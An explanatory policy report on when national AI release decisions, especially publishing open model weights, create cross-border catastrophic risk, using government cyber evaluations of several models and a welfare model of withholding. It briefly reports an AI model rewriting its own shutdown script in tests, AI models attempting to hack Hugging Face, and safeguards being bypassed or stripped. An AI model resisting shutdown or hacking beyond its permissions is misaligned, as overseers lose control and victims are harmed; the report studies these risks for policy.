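# National AI deployment and open-weight release decisions that create global catastrophic risk

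## When does one country's AI decision become a risk to everyone?

Each country mostly governs artificial intelligence on its own. It sets rules for how schools, employers, hospitals and public offices may use AI, and companies decide within those rules what to build and whom to sell it to. This makes sense when the people who live with the results also live under the government that allowed them. But for a small class of decisions, a company can act lawfully under one country's rules and still raise the danger of a catastrophe in places whose governments had no part in the choice.

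A city picks a chatbot to help residents claim housing or disability benefits. A bad chatbot may misstate the rules and leave someone without money they were owed. But because the claimants live in the city, they can complain to the council, go to court or vote the mayor out, and the city can switch the chatbot off the same afternoon.

The other decision, a real one, concerns GLM-5.3, a model with strong skills at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The Chinese company Z.ai presented it on 14 August 2026 but, because of those skills, held back its weights, the files that let other people run it, for two weeks of further safety work (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). On 28 August Z.ai put the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). The licence asks for a safety review only from organisations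 with yearly revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026).

A hospital in Peru that runs software with an undiscovered flaw had no part in the decision to release the model. The release still affects the hospital's risk, because the model can help its technicians find the flaw and can also help a thief exploit it. The city's chatbot has no comparable effect on anyone in Peru.

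### Weights, hosting and agents

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights therefore has the model itself.

Developers can share a model to very different degrees. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, set out seven levels, from models that nobody outside the company can touch, through chat applications and paid access for programmers, to full publication of weights, code and training data. The line that matters most for global risk runs through the middle of that scale. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can watch how people use it, block an account, repair a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and then run and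 modify the model on their own machines. (People often call such models "open source", but most developers keep the training code and data to themselves.)

Safeguards are the training, filters and access checks meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Users can remove them far more easily from an open-weight model than from a hosted one.

Some AI systems, called agents, also take actions, pursuing a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, a programming environment or an email account. What an agent can do depends on its skill and on its permissions, meaning the actions and resources that somebody has authorised it to use, such as internet access, passwords and money. An agent that a firm runs in one country can reach a server in another within seconds.

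Several parties share these decisions, and publishing the weights changes the position of each.

| Who decides | What they decide | What changes once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, who builds or adapts the model | Whether, when and in what form to release it (the release decision) | The developer cannot take the decision back |
| Deployer, who puts a system into use, like the city | Which model to use, for what task and with which permissions | Anyone with the hardware can become a deployer |
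| User | What to ask for, and what to do with the answer | Users can alter the model itself, safeguards included |
| Government | The rules for everyone on its territory | Copies abroad lie beyond most of those rules |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. Z.ai developed GLM-5.3, and it is also a deployer when it runs the model for paying customers. An organisation's role also doesn't determine whether the consequences of its decisions are local or global. A developer may release a small translation model without harming anyone, while a deployer who gives a capable agent the wrong permissions may cause damage on another continent.

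### Costs that fall on outsiders

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not make it. The usual example is factory smoke, which harms the neighbours while the owner earns money from the goods. Because the owner does not pay for that harm, the factory produces more smoke than it would if one person bore all the costs and received all the gains.

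Transboundary harm is harm in one state that results from activity under another state's jurisdiction or control. Such harm can be small, whereas a global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm worldwide, up to human extinction. *Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi, 2009) cites greenhouse gases and fast-spreading infectious diseases as problems that create a need for decisions above the level of the state.

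Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, put advanced AI in the same category. They worry about malicious users who could apply a model's chemical, biological or hacking abilities anywhere, and about accidents in high-stakes systems. They also point out that a state may regulate its own developers strictly and still be harmed by a model from a laxer jurisdiction, so national rules may fail to protect people even inside the nation that wrote them. If one country's developers must wait while a rival's need not, ministers will hear that safety rules make the nation lose its lead, and Ho and colleagues note that opponents of regulation were already making this argument in 2023.

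Companies face a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer that releases a model gains customers and reputation but bears only part of the potential harm if things go wrong. A developer weighing its own gains and losses will therefore tend to favour release, though this is no reason to assume recklessness, and Z.ai did delay its release.

Withholding a model's weights also harms people in other countries who had no say in the decision, just as the hospital in Peru had no say in the release. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but free weights let researchers and firms in poorer countries adapt one to a neglected language or a local medical system. Anyone arguing for global control has to count both the people harmed by releasing weights and those harmed by withholding them.

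### Three questions for sorting decisions

Most AI decisions impose some cost on somebody outside them. Three questions help to pick out the few that could concern the whole world:

1. Can the harm reach people in other countries?
2. Could it be catastrophic?
3. Is the decision impossible to reverse in time to prevent the harm?

In this report, a decision counts as global if the answer to all three questions is yes. The questions are meant for sorting cases and are not a legal test, so a decision that meets all three may still be lawful. A decision that fails one of them may still be harmful.

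Removing any one of the questions would make the class larger. Without the question about borders, it would include a failure that ruins one country's pension system, which would be dreadful but is for that country's voters and courts to handle. Removing the question about catastrophe would add every scam call and fake video that a foreign model helps to make. These do real damage, but states already have police, courts and treaties to deal with them.

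Reversing a decision helps only if it happens before the harm is done. Nobody can recall published weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think would deter many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find a saved copy. A provider can withdraw a hosted model within minutes, but an agent may finish its work before anyone notices a problem. Releasing a hosted model is therefore reversible in time only if the provider can detect the danger and stop it.

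*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper from the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, draws a similar line. It would limit binding international rules to risks that are "inherently transboundary and potentially catastrophic" and leave ordinary deployment rules to each state. It does not also require that the decision be irreversible. Such a requirement might cause delay, because an international body would have to prove that the provider could not shut the system down. But reversibility still matters, because an international body has much less reason to step in when a national regulator can still correct the mistake.

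### Who should have a say?

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea that outsiders deserve a voice to a maxim in the Roman law of Justinian, that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. In its modern form, the all-affected principle holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. The work illustrates this with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. People outside the United States have no democratic means of objecting, and one government eventually sends soldiers. Releasing a model's weights has much the same structure, since one private actor in one permissive jurisdiction can create winners and losers all over the world.

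The philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle an influential defence in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He points out that a democracy cannot choose its first electorate by voting, because voting requires an electorate. Most countries instead define their electorate by territory or shared history. Goodin argues that this seems reasonable because people who live close together constantly affect one another's interests. If so, the affected interests are what matter, and borders only roughly track them. A government's fishing quota, for example, binds its own fishermen but also affects all the others. Similarly, a national rule on publishing model weights binds developers in that country but changes the risks for everyone else.

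If only those whom a decision actually affects may vote on it, nobody can draw up the electoral roll until the vote is over, because who is affected depends on the outcome. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates this with a choice between two options, each of which would change the situation of a different person. The decision whether to release a model's weights is similar. Publishing them affects the hospital with the flawed software, while withholding them affects, say, a start-up in Nairobi that had planned to adapt the model to Swahili. Both have something at stake before the decision is made, so it would be absurd to give a vote only to the one that the outcome happens to affect.

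Goodin therefore counts everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. This fixes the logic but makes the principle extremely broad. Any dollar or hour spent on one purpose could have gone to another, as Lagerspetz points out, so almost everyone has a possible interest in almost every decision. Goodin accepts this conclusion and writes that, taken strictly, the ideal would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

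On this reading, even the city's chatbot is no longer a local decision. Suppose it replaces a call centre in Manila that the city paid to answer claimants' questions. Stauffacher lists call centres among the export businesses most exposed to AI. The workers in Manila have a stake in the decision, possibly a larger one than most of the city's residents have, but hardly anyone would conclude that they should get a vote on how the city handles benefit claims.

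Goodin sees no danger in an oversized electorate. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argues that people with no stake in a decision would vote at random, so their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters act on prejudice, mistaken ideas of their own interests and "nosy" preferences about how other people should live. A million outsiders could then overrule the thousand people a decision affects. The reply is convincing and applies with some force to AI, where governments disagree deeply about surveillance, speech and welfare and would willingly vote on one another's arrangements.

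Fung and Gray mention weaker forms of influence than a vote, such as a right for outsiders to speak or a duty on decision-makers to review the effects on others. Stilz's *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* reserves the principle for actual participation and treats having one's interests considered as something different. A duty to consider foreigners would be easier to carry out than a world election, but it would not settle which decisions call for it. If the duty covered every decision, a city would have to assess how each software purchase affects every foreigner, which would make most purchases impractical.

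Goodin draws a more useful distinction in the 2011 essay, between who takes part in decisions and what they may decide. He would let the whole world take part but still limit what could be decided. He bases those limits on basic rights and the interests of future generations, not on the size of a risk, but the distinction also applies to AI. An international body for AI could answer to every country and have power over very few decisions. Lagerspetz likewise thinks that a world government, if one existed, should handle only "a handful of very important, genuinely global issues". The all-affected principle cannot be used to identify those issues, because nearly every issue qualifies under it.

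That is why setting the limits of a global body is the central problem, more important than choosing its members or voting system. It needs a scope rule that separates the decisions it may govern from those that stay with states. If the rule is too broad, foreign officials end up reviewing how benefit offices use AI, and if it is too narrow, the body cannot govern the next release of dangerous model weights.

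The three questions above are one possible basis for such a rule, but they leave room for disagreement. GLM-5.3 can do harm across borders and nobody can recall it, but people disagree about whether that harm could be catastrophic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the rival developer Anthropic, judges that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though it grants that defenders benefit too. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) had argued that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release, and that even publishing the weights of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos would have meant "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by that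 view, but nervously. A rule based on catastrophic potential has to specify who settles such disagreements, and on what evidence.

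## What changes once a model's weights are published?

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026. Soon afterwards the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. CAISI never used Z.ai's hosted service, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It didn't need Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai couldn't see or block its queries. The same is true for anyone else who has a copy, including people who intend to cause harm.

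### After the download

The first change is that copies spread. Developers in many countries download the files, some adapt them and post their own versions, and other companies run the model on their servers and sell access to it. Every exact copy works as well as the original. If Z.ai deleted its page the next day, these copies would keep running, and if it later published a safer version, nobody would have to switch to it.

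The developer also loses most of its safeguards. Monitoring, account bans and classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers) operate on the provider's servers and are not part of the weights, so people who download the weights get the model without them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

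Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one kind of safeguard that remains when the weights are published, because the training changes the weights themselves. But anyone who has the weights can change them again, and AISI notes that refusal training is often easy to reverse. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals only by varying the prompts, and it treats the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

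Modification can also add abilities. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. That training more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting security flaws, and Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Japan's AI safety institute also measured more than a doubling, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Few groups have Z.ai's staff and computers, but another large laboratory or a government could do similar work on a model it had downloaded. A safety test on release day therefore doesn't cover the considerably more capable model that somebody may later make from the same weights.

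### Hardware, cost and skill

Someone who has the files may still lack the hardware to run them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Even at half a byte per number, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, nearly fifty times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. CAISI ran the smaller GLM-5.2 on specialised data-centre chips.

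The largest models won't run on home computers, but people can rent the necessary chips by the hour or pay a company that already hosts the model. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. The hardware requirement therefore does little to stop a criminal who can pay for a server. A hosting company may notice misuse and cut off the customer, but a group with its own servers doesn't face that check.

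Skill is a more serious limit, because someone has to set up the model, connect it to the right tools, choose a target and recognise when the model has gone wrong. In AISI's simulated networks, the model also starts with access that a real attacker would first have to obtain. Expert testers may therefore get results that a beginner could not. Skill matters less as models take over more of the work.

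### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most capable models have mostly been closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. To measure how far an open-weight model trails them, testers find an older closed model with about the same score and count the months between the two release dates.

AISI published such a comparison for cyber capabilities in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released. The first set of tests had 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or solving a cryptography problem. The easiest 18 suited a technically minded person with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest eight called for ten or more years of experience. Each model had five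 attempts at every task.

At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest closed models at hacking.

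AISI estimates from these results that the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose result on the range suggests a longer lag.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, against an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so users might pay more or less.

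AISI gives the range results less weight than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. Its ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalls halfway, the score doesn't show whether it lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan. However, the testers made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the study probably understates their abilities slightly. The results also don't cover other dangerous abilities, such as those in biology.

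The caveat that later mattered most was AISI's warning that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in closed models' cyber capability. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest such jumps AISI had ever seen. The open-weight models in the July study had caught up only with closed models from before those jumps.

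Other measurements give lags of similar length. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later analysis for the research group Epoch AI, bases its estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with closed models. On a broader index of general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of about four months since January 2026.

### What defenders can do with a few months

People who protect computer systems can use the lag to prepare. If a closed model can find a kind of flaw today, they can expect a model without enforceable safeguards to find it within months. Anthropic tried to use this period by giving Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

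Finding a software flaw protects nobody until a fix reaches the affected machines, and publishing the fix can reveal the flaw. The maker of the Firefox browser publishes some fixes before sending them as updates to the browser's roughly 200 million users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use such a fix to develop an attack with about $1,000 of computing. The attack worked against six recent releases of the browser.

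So the same few months help some defenders far more than others. A bank that installs updates within days can benefit from most of the fixes others make in that time. If the hospital in Peru depends on a scanner whose manufacturer updates the software once a year, those months may pass before the first fix arrives. The lag also reflects only what developers have done so far, and it would disappear if a leading developer published the weights of its best model.

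### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company based in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together and first published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

The institutes used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a test containing 41 real flaws from the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model scores more points the further it progresses from triggering a flaw towards full control of the target. For comparison, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average ExploitBench score for the leading American models.

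| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the American models. It completed the full network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, although failed attempts on a real network might alert defenders.

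Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on, so for a malicious user the practical difference between Kimi K3 and the American models is smaller than the table suggests.

GLM-5.2's safeguards had been more uneven. CAISI found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating a malicious purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model also refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Deciding what a model should refuse is difficult partly because honest security testers also build attacks to check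 their own systems, and a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them.

The Kimi K3 evaluation was preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a selection of tests, and they estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone. Small differences in set-up also change the scores. CAISI had earlier measured 21% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, compared with 24% in the joint evaluation, but that difference is too small to explain the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models.

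The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned largely from the answers of Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. This could explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks, but it remains a guess. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of copying in this way.

### Open-weight models since the summer

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in late August, was the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, according to a CAISI assessment of 17 September cited by Fasano and colleagues. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In simulated tests at Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues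 got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding agrees with what government institutes found in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

Moonshot tried a different precaution with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October with the weights to follow by 4 November. It removed cyber-related material from the training data so that the model would have fewer dangerous skills from the start. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's stated aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

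Constantin reports Moonshot's own figures from an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, in which a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The cuts lowered the score by about ten percentage points, while the rest of the training had raised it nearly sixty points above Kimi K3's 33.3%. The released model scored slightly below DeepSeek's rival V4.1-Flash, at 85.7%, so on this test Moonshot kept to its aim. (The next section covers marginal risk, meaning how much risk a release adds when a similar model is already available.) An advantage of leaving skills out over refusal training is that a user can't restore them just by removing a refusal. But someone with enough data and computing power could still train the model further to add them.

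AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports results from three new ranges with stronger security measures than the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on them as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. No open-weight model had reached that level before, although neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The July study had left open whether open-weight models would make the leap, and the December results showed that they had done so within about half a year.

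AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had "broadly held". Because closed models keep improving, a steady gap means that the models anyone can download keep improving too. Someone who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in November got far more hacking ability than GLM-5.2 had offered in June.

### What people gain from open weights

The hospital in Peru could run an open-weight model on machines it controls, so patient records would never have to leave its network. No company in California or Beijing could change the model overnight, raise its price or withdraw it. AISI counts this stability among the benefits of open weights, along with privacy and the freedom to adapt a model to a particular task. The model is stable because the developer can no longer interfere with it, which is also why publication is dangerous.

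Publication also helps outside researchers, because some safety research requires direct access to the weights, including part of AISI's work on how models function internally. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers across cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics, but could run only a narrower set of tests on the hosted Kimi K3. If researchers get full access only at publication, they may discover a serious danger too late for the developer to withhold the weights. Developers could avoid this by giving trusted testers the weights before publishing them.

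Open weights also make it harder for companies that sell closed models to charge high prices when customers can choose a free model of nearly the same quality. By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a demanding test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The low costs in AISI's study also help defenders, because a security team can search its own software for flaws as cheaply as an attacker can.

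Defenders already use open-weight models. The security firm Graphistry recommended GLM-5.2 for cybersecurity investigations, the first open-weight model it had found good enough, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes OpenVuln, a service Z.ai launched alongside GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations check and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, which could well include a hospital's. When OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used open-weight models to help fend them off, The Decoder reports.

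## How much danger does one release add, and would withholding it help?

Moonshot tried to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro's marginal risk low by cutting hacking material from the model's training data. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

If criminals can already run GLM-5.3, a second model with the same hacking skill gives them little new. Blaming the second model for everything it can do would count harm that would have happened without it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) credits Sayash Kapoor and colleagues with the argument that people should measure an open model's risk against its substitutes. In its draft guidance on misuse, NIST, the US standards agency, also asks developers to consider marginal risk.

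Bengio and colleagues object in the *International AI Safety Report* that small increases in risk can add up to a large cumulative risk. Suppose a regulator accepts any model that is at most 5% more capable than the best one already public. No single release would look alarming, but fifteen in a row at that limit would more than double the capability of the best public model without any developer breaking the rule.

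Measuring the marginal risk of each release separately can miss the risk that several releases create together. Suppose two companies are about to publish equally capable models. Each can correctly say that its own release hardly matters because the other model will be out next week, but together the two releases give the public a capability it would otherwise lack. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible measure for a company that can control only its own release, but a poor one for anyone who could influence both.

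### How long would people have to wait?

Withholding a model rarely keeps its abilities from everyone for good. Some people will steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or buy access through an intermediary. Others will wait until a competitor publishes a similar model. Commey's paper is an attempt to work out which groups would wait longest.

In the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per year, so its chance of finding one in the next month is the same however long it has already been looking. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt).

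Let q stand for how useful the withheld model would be to the group. If the developer publishes it now, the group has all of q at time t. If the developer withholds it, the group may have found an equivalent by then anyway, with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Publication therefore adds only the difference:

**added capability = q × e^(−λt)**

Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to everyone, the formula gives these results:

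| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Added by release, after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95) | about 13 months | 39% of q | 15% of q |
| Defenders (λ = 0.70) | about 17 months | 50% of q | 25% of q |
| Opportunistic attackers with no substitute (λ near 0) | indefinite | nearly all of q | nearly all of q |

Defenders gain more from the release than sophisticated attackers do, because defenders would otherwise have waited longer for an equivalent model. At these rates, withholding the model keeps it from a hospital's security staff for longer than from a foreign spy agency. If the agency already has an equivalent model, withholding this one doesn't reduce the agency's abilities.

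The bottom row supports the opposite policy. Opportunists are people who wouldn't steal weights or train their own model but would misuse one they could download. The risk they pose depends almost entirely on whether the model is published.

The comparison between the first two rows is also sensitive to the assumed values. Commey's baseline makes the model somewhat more useful to attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, after a year release adds almost as much to attackers (0.43) as to defenders (0.47). It adds more to attackers for roughly the first seven months, when the fewest machines will have fixes for the flaws the new model can find. Commey also gives an example with the speeds reversed, in which defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at 0.2. Release then adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders.

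Another problem is that the model treats each group's search for a substitute as independent. One of the most likely substitutes is another company's open-weight release, which reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the model rules out such common shocks. The more these shocks matter, the closer the two rates become, and the weaker the argument that withholding mainly hurts defenders.

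### From capability to harm

The formula measures who gains capability, but a decision about release also depends on what they do with it. Commey therefore builds a larger model that includes the benefits of ordinary use, the harm opportunists cause, the number of defenders each policy reaches, and a one-off loss because nobody can recall published weights. The table compares welfare under four policies in arbitrary units, where a higher (less negative) number is better.

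| Policy | What the developer does | Welfare with baseline assumptions | Share of 2,048 sets of assumptions in which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Hosts the model or vets its users | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders the model, then publishes it | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | Publishes at once, with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
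| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Publishes at once, with almost none | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The last column shows how often each policy came first across the ranges Commey chose, not the probability that each policy is right. The results depend heavily on those ranges. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Within the original ranges, it came first in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest quarter.

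In the model, safeguards still do some good even if an expert can remove them. Under the baseline assumptions, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse but make legitimate defensive work 13% less effective. This is why publishing with safeguards does much better than publishing with hardly any, even though sophisticated attackers get the same help either way.

For a global catastrophe, the most important input is the one-off loss. Commey sets it at 0.38 units for open weights with safeguards and at zero for controlled access, and labels all the baseline values as illustrative. Someone who thinks a release carries even a small chance of killing millions of people would enter a far larger number, and the model would strongly favor controlled access, while someone who finds such a disaster implausible would enter a smaller number and release the weights. The model can't settle their disagreement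 because their estimates of the loss are inputs to it.

The waiting times are assumptions too. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders need to find a substitute and how many attackers only a public release would enable. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones compares release dates, so it doesn't show how long attackers and defenders would wait. A criminal group may need longer to put a new model to use, and a state may have had its own model for a year.

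### Would a head start help?

Giving defenders the model first was the best policy in the baseline. The best early-access window was 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so the length itself means little.

A head start protects people only if defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. In the baseline, defenders take about five months on average to put protection in place. If defenders finish at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that defenders finish in time is μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)).

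OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing the model. With Commey's baseline rates, a window of that length gives defenders about a 66% chance. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the hosted model, which gives defenders about a 7% chance at the same rates.

More time helps only if defenders are quick enough to use it. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average, while attackers find a substitute in three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely improve the odds. A developer that offers a head start should therefore say which systems it expects defenders to protect and check that they have done so, instead of relying on a fixed date.

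### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

DeepSeek has tried to turn such considerations into a company policy. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary restating its commitment to open weights and setting out when it would keep weights private. By the next day the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), so it is unclear whether the rules still apply as published.

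DeepSeek decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before publishing weights, the company tests the model without the external guardrails that it runs on its own servers. The evaluator Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without those guardrails and in 12% with them.

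The tests cover four areas:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large numbers of people
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down the model

According to 赵 (2026), *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek rates each area separately and ignores the model's overall ranking. This makes sense because a mediocre model could still be unusually good at one dangerous task. Each rating depends on how the candidate compares with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models.

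| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without guardrails and approval from the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No publication unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin, which the company records internally |

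DeepSeek's red lines are levels of danger it treats as unacceptable whatever its competitors have released. It takes them from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For L2 models, the company also has to consider releasing in stages, and it prioritizes mitigations that keep working after publication, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). If the remaining risk is too high, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capabilities, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

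### Do small steps still add up?

The tiers alone don't prevent accumulation, because both points of comparison rise as other models improve. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a cyber test and the best closed model scores 90. A new model that scores 62 falls into L2 and gets a full review. Once its weights are public, a model that scores 61 drops from L2 to L1 and needs only a routine assessment. If the best closed model then improves to 110, a model that scores 95 drops from L3 to L2. Both models move down a tier without becoming any safer. A careless rival can also raise the open-weight comparison point by publishing first, so the least cautious developer partly determines how much scrutiny DeepSeek's own models get.

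The policy addresses this with red lines. A model that raises the open-weight baseline must beat the strongest open model, which puts it in at least L2, and every L2 model gets a red-line analysis. DeepSeek also records the marginal and cumulative contribution for each risk, according to 程. If the company draws its red lines in the right places and applies them honestly, a long series of small steps should stop before it reaches a red line.

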